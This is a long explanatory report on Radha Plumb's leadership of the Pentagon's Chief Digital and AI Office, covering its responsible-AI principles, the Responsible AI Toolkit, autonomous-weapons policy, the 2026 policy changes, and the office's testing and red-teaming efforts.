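# Radha Plumb on responsible AI and risk management at the US Department of Defense

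## Plumb's office and the Pentagon rules on AI she inherited

Radha Iyengar Plumb is an American economist who headed the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) of the US Department of Defense from April 2024 until the change of administration in January 2025. The Trump administration also calls the department (DoD, or the Pentagon) the Department of War. The CDAO supplied data and AI systems to the whole department and oversaw "responsible AI", DoD's name for the policies and practices meant to keep its AI lawful, dependable and under human responsibility. Plumb argued that such measures help the military field AI faster. Nearly all the rules she worked under predated her time in the job, and the most detailed ones issued during it lasted less than two years.

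### An economist at the CDAO

Much of Plumb's earlier work measured whether policies achieved their aims. Her official biography, the Department of Defense's *Radha Iyengar Plumb*, lists a Princeton doctorate in economics, research on policies to reduce violence, and civilian assessment work in Afghanistan for the counterinsurgency campaign. She was later a senior economist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that does much of its work for the military. She then became global head of policy analysis at Facebook, and at Google she directed research for trust and safety, the part of a technology company that deals with abuse of its products.

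Plumb joined the Pentagon in 2021 as chief of staff to Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary of defense. She then moved to the number-two post in acquisition and sustainment, the office that oversees how DoD buys and maintains equipment, and took over the CDAO on 9 April 2024. She thought her acquisition experience mattered. In July 2024 she told Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that people tend to focus on the technology, although much of the government's work is getting it through acquisition. The transcript, CSIS's *AI Transformation at the DOD* (2024), is the fullest account of how she saw the CDAO.

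The CDAO was then two years old, and she was its second head. DoD had formed it from four existing groups: the chief data officer's staff, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, a team of software troubleshooters called the Defense Digital Service, and the team behind Advana, an analytics platform that began as a tool for the Pentagon's accountants. Plumb grouped the combined work under three words, "enable, scale, speed".

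"Enable" covered policy, purchasing methods, and the shared facilities that projects need before they can start. One of these was SUNet, an environment where a company can try its software against DoD data without first getting onto a military network. "Scale" meant running the platforms that the whole department uses. "Speed" meant picking a few urgent problems and paying to solve them quickly, especially CJADC2, DoD's effort to connect sensors and commanders across the armed services.

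Responsible AI came under "enable", along with SUNet and the testing infrastructure. Plumb's example was the Responsible AI Toolkit, a set of questions, worksheets and software for project teams. "We don't just write the policies on what responsible AI means," she told Allen; her staff also turned them into tools teams could apply to a particular system.

By Allen's figures, the CDAO had asked for about $650 million in research, development and testing money for fiscal year 2025, inside a department that spends more than $800 billion a year. Plumb called the infrastructure part of it seed money. She said that the army, navy and air force held most of the investment, and that her office would usually not choose applications because it was not close enough to the people who would use them. So the CDAO could offer guidance, test facilities and a toolkit, but the projects that would use them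 generally belonged to others.

A CDAO group called Task Force Lima was then finishing its recommendations on generative AI (models that produce text, images and other content). Plumb wanted the office's guidance to set outer limits and let people across DoD experiment within them. She called this "responsible risk taking" and expected some of the experiments to fail.

In a May 2024 speech, Plumb listed responsible and ethical adoption of AI among the areas where the CDAO had already made big strides. She proposed to "mature, institutionalize and sustain" the gains. Clark (2024) reported the speech for the department's news service in *DOD's AI Chief Aims to Build on Long Strides*.

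### The five principles and the 2022 strategy

The oldest of the general rules are five ethical principles, which Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted in February 2020 on the advice of the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers. They apply to AI used in combat and in back offices. They are short and rather abstract, so it helps to think of them applied to a specific system, such as a program that picks out vehicles in drone video.

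Under the "responsible" principle, DoD staff must exercise appropriate judgment and care. They remain answerable for developing, deploying and using AI, so an officer who orders a bad strike cannot blame the software.

"Equitable" means the department takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias. If most of the training video came from one region, the program may do worse elsewhere and mistake civilian trucks for military ones. Developers have to look for that kind of bias and reduce it.

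"Traceable" means that the relevant staff should understand how the program works and how its makers built it, and that the methods, data sources and design documents should be open to audit.

A "reliable" system has explicit, well-defined uses, and DoD tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses for as long as the system is in service. For example, good test results on daytime video would not justify using the system at night.

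The "governable" principle requires engineers to build AI systems that do their intended job and can detect and avoid unintended consequences. People must also be able to disengage or deactivate a system that starts behaving in unintended ways.

The principles contain no numerical thresholds. They don't specify how much judgment is "appropriate" or how many misidentified trucks make a program unreliable. Esper's memorandum left those decisions to whoever would apply the principles, and for two years DoD had no department-wide plan for applying them.

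In June 2022, Hicks signed the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, which is organized under six tenets. The first is governance, which covers who oversees AI and who answers for it. The second, "warfighter trust", means that training and testing should give troops grounds for relying on a system. Under the third, teams must consider risk throughout a product's life, starting with the first design and contract. Under the fourth, "requirements validation", officials must consider AI risks when they decide what the military needs. The last two concern cooperation with industry, universities and allies, and a workforce that knows enough about AI to do all this.

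Hicks named the offices responsible for each goal. The CDAO coordinated the work and led many of the tasks, and other parts of the Pentagon and the armed services had tasks of their own. One task was the toolkit, which the CDAO released in November 2023, five months before Plumb arrived. The office added a version for generative AI in December 2024, during her term.

### Weapons: Directive 3000.09

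A separate, older rule, Directive 3000.09, governs autonomy in weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on autonomous weapons recounts that Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary, issued it in November 2012. That was well before DoD had any general policy on AI. Hicks approved the current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which took effect on 25 January 2023.

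The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, as when a missile homes in on a ship the operator chose. A weapon can meet either definition with or without AI. The directive generally doesn't cover software that only advises a commander, for instance by suggesting targets, however sophisticated it is.

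Designers of both kinds of weapon must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise that judgment in advance, when deciding where to release a weapon, for how long, and against what class of target. DoD's rule does not require a human to approve each shot, though people often read it that way. US officials have described "appropriate" as a flexible word whose meaning varies with the weapon and the situation.

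Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office led the 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" and sets requirements instead. The main requirement is review by senior officials. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins. A second review takes place before the weapon is fielded, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. The reviewers look at testing, the risk of unintended engagements, whether the weapon stays within the time and area its commander set, and the legal assessment. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons and some human-supervised defensive systems, such as those that shoot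 down missiles aimed at a ship or base. The deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need.

The 2023 revision of this older rule added a requirement that AI in weapons be consistent with the five principles and the 2022 strategy. It also created a working group to help projects prepare for review.

This mattered to Plumb's office because its first large package of shared data, computing and testing resources, Alpha-1, was for autonomous systems, and the office was working on Replicator, a program to field such systems quickly and in large numbers. In her conversation with Allen at CSIS, Plumb described command software as a way to turn large amounts of sensor data into a form commanders can use to make decisions. She also said Hicks had been willing to declare the first version of CJADC2 a success because an operator could use it to complete a mission, and that good technology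 with a good display would not have been enough. Those remarks put a person at the center of one command system, but during her term the rule on who decides to use force was still the one in Directive 3000.09.

### The October 2024 memorandum

The White House made the largest addition to the rules during Plumb's tenure. On 24 October 2024 President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25, which directed the military and the intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and to manage its risks. A companion framework listed things agencies may not do with AI, a list the earlier rules lacked.

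The prohibited uses included tracking people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights, and inferring someone's religion or ethnicity from biometric data alone. They also included relying on AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff, and using AI to take humans out of actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

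Agencies could pursue "high-impact" uses, the category below the prohibited ones, under conditions. One example was identifying a person in real time from biometrics alone as a basis for military action. Before such a use, an agency had to weigh the expected benefit against the risks, check the quality of the data, and test the system in realistic conditions. Once the system was running, trained people had to oversee it and the agency had to keep monitoring it. A chief AI officer could waive a requirement but had to keep a record of the waiver.

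The framework is quite concrete compared with terms like "reliable" or "governable". An official could read it and find out whether a proposed use was forbidden, subject to conditions or neither. Plumb's office had less than three months to work with it before the administration changed.

### What was still in force in late 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump replaced the 2024 memorandum with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It rescinds the earlier memorandum "and associated guidance", which includes the companion framework and its lists of prohibited and high-impact uses. Some of the listed uses remain illegal under the Constitution, but the conditions on casualty estimates were policy, and the framework that set them has been rescinded.

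Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift from putting governance first to putting speed of adoption first. The privacy group EPIC went further in its response, titled *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). The memorandum gives some support to both readings, but it keeps a good deal about safety. Trump ordered that military AI be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", called for standard testing methods within 120 days, and held commanders accountable for lawful use. He defined controllability as the ability to monitor and correct a system, which is close to "governable". "Traceable" has no obvious counterpart. A ban on embedding "ideological bias" replaces "equitable", but that is a different concern from a program that misreads trucks in an unfamiliar region.

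Trump also ordered a new governance policy for AI in national security systems within 90 days, consistent where appropriate with the rules for civilian agencies. Those rules have their own category of high-impact uses, so the new policy could bring back part of the 2024 approach. A classified annex was due within the same 90 days, so some of the details may never be public.

Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. That deadline fell on 3 September 2026, and the latest version known to be public still dates from January 2023. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona objected to the pace within a week of the order. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked what would offset the risks if a revision sped up fielding, compressed testing or curtailed human judgment over the use of force. According to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*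 (Liang, 2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee's defense bill for fiscal year 2027 would set a framework for autonomous weapons built around human judgment, while urging the Pentagon to make the most of the technology.

Trump's memorandum does not mention the 2020 principles or the 2022 strategy, but it requires agencies to bring all their relevant policies into line with it, so both are open to revision. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, was still treating DoD's responsible AI guidelines as a working standard in October 2026, when it reported that projects do not always follow them closely, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

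### The office after Plumb

When Plumb led the CDAO, it reported directly to the deputy secretary. In August 2025 the Pentagon moved it down a level, to report to the under secretary for research and engineering, a change Plumb criticized.

In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and on 13 November the CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office, as Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reported. Its head, Cameron Stanley, said existing programs would continue without interruption. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) pointed out that the new term does not change any existing regulation. But it has become harder to tell who does what. By 24 November the office's website listed only Stanley and a principal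 deputy, Andy Mapes, and Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who was running the Maven Smart System, the military's main AI software for command and intelligence.

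## How the Responsible AI Toolkit turns principles into project steps

Plumb said the Responsible AI Toolkit "translates these principles into reality". When her office released a version for generative AI on 11 December 2024, she added that turning rules into tools would help the military deploy new systems quickly. She reasoned in CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024) that DoD can't speed up its use of AI unless leaders and troops trust it.

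### From the 2023 toolkit to the GenAI Toolkit

The two main parts of the 2023 toolkit are a long set of questions that follows a project from start to finish and a catalog of about 70 tools for answering them. To build it, CDAO staff went through the five ethical principles phrase by phrase and worked out what a project would have to do to satisfy each one. They also searched the market for existing tools. Where they found none for a phrase, they knew they would have to develop one.

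The guide to the US Department of Defense's *Responsible AI Toolkit* gives the example of a program that detects and tracks objects. Under the "governable" principle, the program must be able to "detect and avoid unintended consequences", which is hard to test as written. CDAO staff narrowed this to whether the program can detect when its results may be unreliable, which engineers can measure. One type of tool estimates how uncertain each identification is, and another flags images unlike anything in the training data, such as snow-covered trucks for a program trained on desert video. These tools address only part of the principle. Someone still has to decide how much uncertainty is too much, and operators still need a way to switch the program off.

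Most of the tools are open-source products that industry already uses. The US Department of Defense's *RAI Tools List* warns that listing a tool is not an endorsement, and that staff must go through the normal approval process before using it. A team that finds a suitable tool may therefore have to wait to use it.

The GenAI Toolkit keeps the structure and much of the content of the 2023 version, with new or rewritten questions and 33 more tools, for a total of about 100. It is meant to put into practice the DoD memorandum Guidelines & Guardrails for Governance of Generative AI. That memorandum gave DoD's components (the armed services, commands and agencies) guidance on dealing with the risks of generative AI before they cause trouble. The toolkit supplies the worksheets and software for doing so.

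The same month, the office's generative AI task force warned that language models make things up, produce outputs nobody can fully explain, and have security weaknesses of their own, and that the methods for testing them are limited. CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024) concluded that leaders should deploy generative AI only in situations that suit it. The new toolkit therefore includes a prescreening guide that teams can use to decide whether generative AI is the right technology.

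### Seven stages and one invented project

The questions follow seven stages: intake, ideation, assessment, development or acquisition, TEVV (test, evaluation, verification and validation), integration and deployment, and use. Six activities, whose initials spell SHIELD, run alongside the stages but correspond to them only roughly. Teams set foundations, hone operationalizations (choose measurements), improve and innovate, evaluate progress, log for traceability, and detect problems through continuous monitoring.

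Every project, whatever its level of risk, should deal with the questions labelled "gate" before it moves to the next stage. The project's own experts often have to set the specific criteria for passing a gate, such as an acceptable error rate. Each question also has tags for the people it concerns, such as data engineers, testers or privacy staff, so that they can filter out questions that don't apply to them.

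Suppose an air base wants a language model to summarize aircraft maintenance logs. Mechanics write dozens of short entries about each aircraft, and a supervisor coming on shift would rather read one page. The base, its staff, all its figures and the specific gates the team sets are fictional.

At intake, the team describes the need and works through the prescreening guide (Appendix 11 of the GenAI Toolkit). The guide covers suitability, feasibility and advisability. Language models are suited to summarizing free text, but an ordinary database is better at counting how often the same pump has leaked. Feasibility depends on whether the base has usable logs, enough computing power and an approved network to run the model on. Task Force Lima found that even the most advanced pilots were short of computing power.

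Advisability is about whether the base should go ahead even if it can. By combining log entries that are harmless on their own, a model might reveal how many aircraft are fit to fly. The task force listed this problem, "classification by aggregation", among those that still needed research. The team decides to go ahead with a narrower project, in which the model will summarize logs for the shift handover but won't assess whether an aircraft can fly. The team records that limit in the prescreening and makes the completed prescreening the first gate.

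During ideation, the team works out which laws and policies apply and what could go wrong. It uses the DoD AI Guide on Risk (Appendix 1), which sorts the sources of risk into social, technological, operational, political, economic and sustainability factors. The team also uses the guide to examine how one risk contributes to another. In this example, the model will sometimes leave things out, which is a technological risk. On a short-staffed night, supervisors may stop reading the original entries, which is an operational risk. Each is tolerable while the other is under control, but together they could let a faulty aircraft fly.

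The team turns this into a statement of concern, a short record of a risk or opportunity that stays with the project to the end. It writes on the worksheet in Appendix 4 that the summary may omit a fault that several mechanics reported in different words, so that a supervisor releases the aircraft without knowing about it. The team rates the likelihood "occasional", which is a guess at this point, and the impact "catastrophic", because a hydraulic leak can bring down an aircraft. To mitigate the risk, it proposes a simple separate program that counts repeat repairs to the same part and prints the count above the summary. The team records an opportunity in a second statement, since the same count might expose a bad batch of pumps.

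Someone also has to be accountable for the risk. When CDAO released the first toolkit, it promised a "responsibility flows" tool to clarify who is responsible for setting the gates and getting through them. Appendix 5 of the GenAI Toolkit has a questionnaire for this. At the fictional base, the risk holder is the colonel in charge of maintenance, who alone can accept the chance of a missed fault. The colonel's name goes on the worksheet next to the concern. The contractor is responsible for repairing the model, and the shift supervisor still signs off each aircraft.

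In the assessment stage, the team decides how to measure the problem. It collects 400 old logs that each contain a known recurring fault and writes a test plan around them. To pass, the model and the repeat counter together may miss no more than two of these faults. The team and the colonel set this limit. CDAO planned to suggest benchmarks and test measures for common uses in later versions of the toolkit, but each project would still have to judge what was good enough.

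The next step is development or acquisition. The base buys the model and builds the counter itself. The contract requires the vendor to keep the model version fixed and to give notice before changing it. The team also fills in a data card, a short description of where the data came from, and a model card, a short description of what the model does badly. It updates the statement of concern to show that the mitigation now exists. The colonel won't let testing begin until the cards are complete.

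In TEVV, the team measures the likelihood it had previously guessed. The model on its own misses 12 of the 400 faults, or 3%. The base produces 60 summaries a day, and about three of them cover an aircraft with a recurring fault, so the model would miss one roughly every 11 days. The counter catches 11 of the 12 misses. That leaves one miss in 400, which increases the expected gap between misses to about 133 days, and the project passes its gate.

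The colonel might still hesitate, because a single miss in 400 is weak evidence and the true rate could easily be several times higher. So the team adds a second mitigation to the worksheet, requiring supervisors to read the original entries before they release an aircraft that has had repeat repairs.

Before integration and deployment, the team checks that its documents are in order and obtains an authority to operate, the security approval a system needs to run on a DoD network. It also trains the supervisors and writes a rollback plan. If the system misses two recurring faults in a month, or the vendor changes the model without notice, the base switches the summaries off and supervisors go back to the full logs on the same shift. To stay in practice, supervisors work one shift a month without summaries. The colonel won't let the system go live until they have completed the first of these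 shifts.

The team keeps monitoring the system once it is in use. Checking summaries for aircraft with repeat repairs is better than checking random ones, because that is where the omissions that matter will be. If a mechanic checked 50 random summaries a week, only two or three would involve a recurring fault. At the model's 3% omission rate, the mechanic would wait about three months to see one omission. The team records the results of its checks. When the vendor offers a new version of the model, the team reopens the statement of concern and runs the 400 logs again.

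For this project, the toolkit does roughly what Plumb said it would. It has turned "reliable" into a test with a pass mark and "governable" into a switch that supervisors have practiced using. But much of the work depended on the team taking its first worksheet seriously.

### How much a project can leave out

The 2023 toolkit is voluntary and has no legal or policy authority of its own. A team can use a single tool from the catalog and ignore the questions, or use a "LITE" version, built around the gates, with only the most critical items. In September 2025 Matthew Johnson, DoD's chief of responsible AI, presented an online version with a similar option, the "Rapid Deployment Toolkit", that shows only the most essential questions. His slides, *Operationalizing AI Assurance* (Johnson, 2025), also show filters by role and a way to export the results.

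This makes sense because DoD's projects run from weapons to office software, and an error rate that is fine for meeting minutes would be far too high for a targeting system. A team drafting minutes shouldn't have to do everything the air base did. Teams might also avoid the full process if they find it too slow, and a short version is better than nothing.

A team has to judge its project's level of risk before it has done much of the work that would reveal the risk. Someone at the air base could reasonably have described the project as an office tool for summarizing text. It would then have looked low-risk, the team would have skipped most of the questions, and nobody would have written down the concern about hydraulic leaks. The gates are a partial safeguard because they apply at every level of risk, but the team can influence the pass mark and usually wants to pass. The US Department of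 Defense advises even very small teams to go through all the steps, but it can't require them to through a voluntary toolkit.

Officials outside the project can apply some of the missing pressure. The toolkit's paperwork is useful in legal reviews and in applications for an authority to operate, and a weapons project can use it to show that it has planned for the ethical principles, as Directive 3000.09 requires. Outside pressure probably works best for weapons, because senior officials can refuse approval. The maintenance model isn't a weapon, and although it needs an authority to operate, that is a security approval, and a secure system can still miss a leak.

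Otherwise it is up to each component, because the CDAO designed the GenAI Toolkit to support what it called a "federated approach", in which components run their own governance. The Army had already cited the 2023 version in a June 2024 memorandum on generative AI, for the guardrails that such systems may need (US Army, 2024). The memorandum also called for testing in a controlled environment. It required an authorizing official's approval before anyone used government data to create or retrain a model, but left projects considerable discretion in using the toolkit.

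### Evidence of use, and the toolkit in late 2026

DoD intended to find out whether the toolkit worked. August 2024 webinar slides from CSIAC, a DoD-funded information center, describe the toolkit as a way to track how responsible AI affects mission success (*The DoD's Approach to Responsible AI and the RAI Toolkit*, 2024). The slides also list dashboards where executives could see each project's progress, risks and compliance.

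DoD does not appear to have published any totals from those dashboards. There is no known public count of the projects that used either toolkit, or comparison of their results with other projects' results. Johnson described the toolkit's features in some detail in 2025 but gave no usage figures. Even a count would not settle Plumb's claim about rapid deployment, because well-run teams are probably more likely to use a voluntary toolkit and might have finished sooner anyway.

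The closest thing to outside evidence is the Government Accountability Office's October 2026 report, but its finding about lapses concerns the responsible AI guidelines in general, so it can't show whether teams that used the toolkit did any better. The GAO also looked at staffing, and *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office responsible for overseeing the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorized positions as of February 2026. Three people would have struggled, alongside their other work, to update the GenAI Toolkit regularly and merge it into the web version of the older one, as the CDAO had promised in 2024.

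The toolkit outlasted the administration that created it, at least for a while. In January 2026 the Pentagon issued an AI strategy with a section on responsible AI subtitled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Defense One (2026) counted responsible AI among the "blockers" the strategy was meant to remove. Yet in July the office's page on its *AI Rapid Capabilities Cell*, the team that runs generative AI pilots, still offered the GenAI Toolkit for download. A self-assessment called *Pathway to AI Readiness* still included a question about whether teams were using the older toolkit effectively.

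When the office changed its name in November 2026, it moved its public resources to a new website, SI.mil. The toolkit does not appear in the announcement as Newsroom America reported it. Experts who spoke to Vincent later that month urged the office to share as much with the public as the CDAO had. The latest known public account of work on the toolkit is Johnson's, from September 2025.

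## Testing AI systems before and after they are fielded

When a team using the toolkit reaches the testing stage, it needs military data, computing power and somewhere to run the tests. Companies new to defense work often had no way to get these. When Plumb spoke at CSIS in July 2024, Allen recalled from his time at the Pentagon how hard it was for a private company's AI model to get access to a DoD network or dataset. Plumb described a route from commercial prototype to fielded system that was meant to fix this.

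### From prototype to fielded system

Trials begin in SUNet, on unclassified DoD data. Suppose a company sells a program that steers small drones around obstacles. Its engineers could find out early in SUNet that the program performs poorly on military camera footage. CDAO staff could use the same environment for formal testing, including some of the responsible AI checks.

If the program did well, the company would need labeled data, in this case footage in which people have marked the obstacles, to train the program and score its results. It would also need more computing power, test facilities and the paperwork that DoD requires before it buys in quantity. Alpha-1 brings these together for autonomous systems and builds on SUNet.

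Plumb also wanted Alpha-1's test records to be useful to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose office independently judges whether weapons work in combat conditions. Her staff were asking that office which records it would need. With the right records, the independent testers could save a lot of time by drawing on the drone program's earlier test runs. But a developer's records cover only the conditions that somebody thought to test, so the office would still have to look for others.

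Allen said the budget request for fiscal year 2025 included $150 million for "AI scaffolding", which covers support like Alpha-1's, and $198 million for "foundational enablers", which include SUNet. At first the CDAO would pay for autonomy projects that used the service. If demand grew, the armed services would share the cost, and projects for other uses could bring their own money.

Plumb's plan was to take one type of system through the whole process, learn what held it up, and do it faster the next time. She told Allen that some prototypes should die in the "valley of death", the gap between a working prototype and a funded program that people in defense often complain about. When Allen asked who was using the service, she talked about agreements and partnerships, mainly around Replicator, but did not name a system that had completed the process.

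### Experiments every 90 days

The CDAO had a longer record with the Global Information Dominance Experiments (GIDE), a series of exercises for trying out command software. The exercises addressed a problem Plumb had encountered in Afghanistan, where she read numbers off one computer and typed them into another.

Each round lasted about 90 days. Staff chose a "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, and looked for places where data failed to get from one step to the next. A software engineer, a data scientist and a military operator then sat side by side, tried a fix, repaired what didn't work and tried again. According to Plumb, teams usually spent 12 to 24 months building software to a central design and another 12 to 24 months testing it, so a command might wait up to four years to use it.

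The exercises produced the first version of CJADC2, the system for connecting sensors and commanders. It combined several projects from the armed services and the CDAO, and Breaking Defense reported that they tested it at the eighth GIDE in December 2023. Plumb took over the CDAO four months later, so most of the credit for this version belongs to the team under her predecessor, Craig Martell.

Plumb has given two figures for how long the work took. In 2024 she said 12 months, which fits the calendar year 2023. Martell (2024) told Congress that the CDAO held four GIDE events that year, and four 90-day rounds take roughly a year. Plumb gave a longer figure in August 2025 in *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, written with Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who had led the revision of Directive 3000.09. Plumb and Horowitz (2025) wrote that the program went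 from "widespread criticism" to a minimum viable capability in eighteen months, and to global deployment six months later.

They did not date the criticism. In 2022, Hicks told the CDAO to relaunch the exercises, according to the defense technology site DefenseScoop. Eighteen months before December 2023 is the middle of that year, so the longer figure probably includes the relaunch and the shorter one only the year of experiments.

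Hicks used a third figure, six months, counting from the summer of 2023, when she challenged the CDAO to deliver by the end of the year. All three figures can be right, but none counts from the start of the project. Allen pointed out that people had been hearing about it for about five years.

The quality of the result is harder to judge. Clark (2024), in *Hicks Announces Delivery of Initial CJADC2 Capability*, reported that Hicks found it fast and reliable but would not say, for security reasons, where it was being used or what for. An operator completing a mission in an exercise is good evidence that people can use the software, but much weaker evidence of how often the software would fail in a war, with an enemy jamming the sensors.

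### Generative AI pilots

Generative AI is harder to test than most command software because the same question can produce a different answer each time. Hicks set up Task Force Lima in August 2023 to work out what DoD should do with the technology. Over 12 months, the task force reviewed hundreds of tasks and sorted them into 15 areas. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon sunsets generative AI task force, launches rapid capabilities cell* lists them. Eight are military, such as intelligence and cyber operations, and seven are administrative, such as procurement and managing health records.

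Two of the limits the task force named make testing particularly hard. When a model hallucinates, or makes things up, the invented sentence reads just like a true one, so a tester has to check it against the source. And since nobody can fully explain how a model arrived at an answer, a tester can't be sure that a correct answer will stay correct when someone words the question differently.

The task force advised DoD to put test teams inside the pilot projects, where they could see how people actually used a model. Its summary for the CDAO warned that purchasing rules written for hardware hinder continuous testing. A vendor may replace a language model within months, whereas a tank changes little after delivery. The task force wanted the CDAO to keep adopting new test methods in coordination with DOT&E.

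Plumb closed the task force on 11 December 2024 and announced a successor, the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell. Her office would run it with the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into DoD. AFCEA's *DoD Folds Task Force Lima Into a More Permanent AI Cell* reported that the cell would test a product, assess whether it worked and whether people used it, and then expand it "if warranted".

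The cell had $100 million from the 2024 and 2025 budgets. Of this, $35 million was for four pilots of the most advanced models, in 90-day rounds like those of GIDE, and about $40 million was for small-business contracts. Another $20 million would pay for computing power and "sandboxes", closed environments where teams could experiment safely. About $5 million would pay for quick trials with users.

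Plumb would not say when the first products would be ready, because that depended on the tests. DoD would test a model, improve it and "rinse and repeat" until it was reliable enough for its intended use. Repeated testing helps only if the tests measure the right thing. On the day she spoke, her office published the task force's warning that test methods for these models were limited.

### Red-teaming in military medicine

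One way to learn more about a model is red-teaming, in which people try to make it fail. The CDAO tried a crowdsourced version in military medicine in the fall of 2024. The Military Health System already had more than 120 AI projects, according to its *2024 Lays the Foundation for Using Artificial Intelligence in Military Medicine* (2025).

The nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran the exercise with the Defense Health Agency and the office that manages DoD's health records systems. More than 200 volunteer clinicians and health care analysts tested how well three popular language models summarized clinical notes and gave medical advice as chatbots. The organizers hid the models' names to prevent bias, and participants used fictional cases to protect patients' privacy.

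The participants produced more than 800 findings of possible weaknesses and biases. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop that some of the biases were related to demographics, but gave few other details (*Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes 'biases that could impact the military's healthcare system'*, 2025).

The total of 800 problems is hard to interpret without knowing how many exchanges participants had with the models. They found a problem in about one in ten exchanges if there were 8,000, but only one in a hundred if there were 80,000. Even the correct rate would not predict how often the models fail in a clinic, because the participants were looking for problems. DoD has not said which model did worst or how many of the findings could have harmed a patient.

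The exercise may be more useful for what the CDAO planned to make from it. In DoD's announcement, carried in OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*, officials promised to turn the findings into benchmark datasets, which are standard sets of test cases for judging future products. A hospital could then run two competing models on the same cases and compare the results. The CDAO was also writing a playbook so that other parts of DoD could run their own exercises. It had held an earlier exercise in spring 2024, with cash rewards for participants.

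### Predicting how AI will perform

Carol Kuntz, an adjunct fellow at CSIS, thinks testing one project at a time is not enough. In *Artificial Intelligence and War* (2025), she argues that DoD can't yet predict how accurate its algorithms will be in war, or how robust they will be when conditions change. She thinks this gap matters because the United States urgently needs military AI to deter China.

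Plumb's main example is a network that would find enemy forces across a whole theater of war, assign weapons to them and fire, perhaps without a person approving each shot. As a hypothetical illustration, suppose such a network has to identify 300 vehicles, and its software got 95% right in tests. It would make about 15 mistakes if the battlefield were like the test. But smoke or a new kind of decoy could fool the software repeatedly, and then there might be 100 mistakes. The commander needs to know about this risk before deciding whether to switch the network on, both to win the battle and to obey the law of war.

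Kuntz grants that some programs have excellent measures, but she found no sign of department-wide measures that could inform such a decision. She considers the five ethical principles worthy but "far from enough". She proposes that the CDAO, with more experts in warfare and analysis, compete with a few senior commanders to develop better tools. After a few years, the defense secretary would choose the most useful. Kuntz used public information, so DoD may have classified tools she couldn't see.

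Plumb's approach does not really answer this objection. SUNet, Alpha-1 and the pilots were ways to test individual products for particular uses, and she said repeatedly that standards would vary by use. A commander could have good tests of 20 separate products and still not know what will happen when they all work together.

By 2026 Plumb was an executive at IBM. In Park Place Technologies' *Can Your LLM Pass an Audit?*, a podcast interview about language models in business, she said there was no "known way to test for accuracy" like those for older systems. A team can check a model against a set of known answers for one job, but there is no established test that would let an auditor trust the model more generally.

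For closely regulated decisions, Plumb proposed limiting the model to a defined set of data and using software that shows which data the model draws on and what triggers each of its actions. Where the law requires a person's judgment, she said a person should review the output and decide, and she advised against trying to replace that step with technology for now.

These are sensible precautions, but they don't establish an error rate. A model can misread a document from an approved set, and a record of its steps mostly helps people find out afterward what went wrong. Human review can catch mistakes if the reviewers have enough time and an independent way to check. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, cite the Patriot missile batteries that shot down a British and an American aircraft over Iraq in 2003, killing three aircrew. The batteries ran largely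 on automatic, and their operators had learned to trust them.

The problem is greater at today's speeds. Kane and Chaudhry report that US forces used the Maven Smart System to generate and prioritize about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran, or one every 86 seconds on average. Each target may have had a longer review than that, since many people can review targets at once. In the latest public test of Maven, in 2024, the system identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. The software may well have improved since then, but nobody outside the program can tell.

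### Test offices and methods in 2025 and 2026

DOT&E, the office that was supposed to reuse Alpha-1's test records, shrank sharply after Plumb left. On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to cut what he called "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions". In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he argued that these functions slowed the delivery of good systems to troops. The order left the office with 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader.

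Reports of the size of the cut differ because they are based on different counts. Military Times (2025) reported that the office had 94 people before the order, which makes the cut about half. The GAO counted authorized civilian posts, which fell by about three quarters, from 126 to 30. Many of those posts were presumably vacant.

Senator Warren's office (2026) quoted the GAO's figures in a letter urging Hegseth to reverse the cuts. The number of programs the testing office oversees fell from 265 to 173. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) mentions several factors behind the drop, so the loss of staff may not explain all of it. But the remaining staff told the GAO that they had to take on more programs, or programs in fields they didn't know. They also lost access to the central store of test data for about two months because Hegseth had ended support from the contractor that managed it.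 Plumb's plan for reusing test records depends on testers having access to them.

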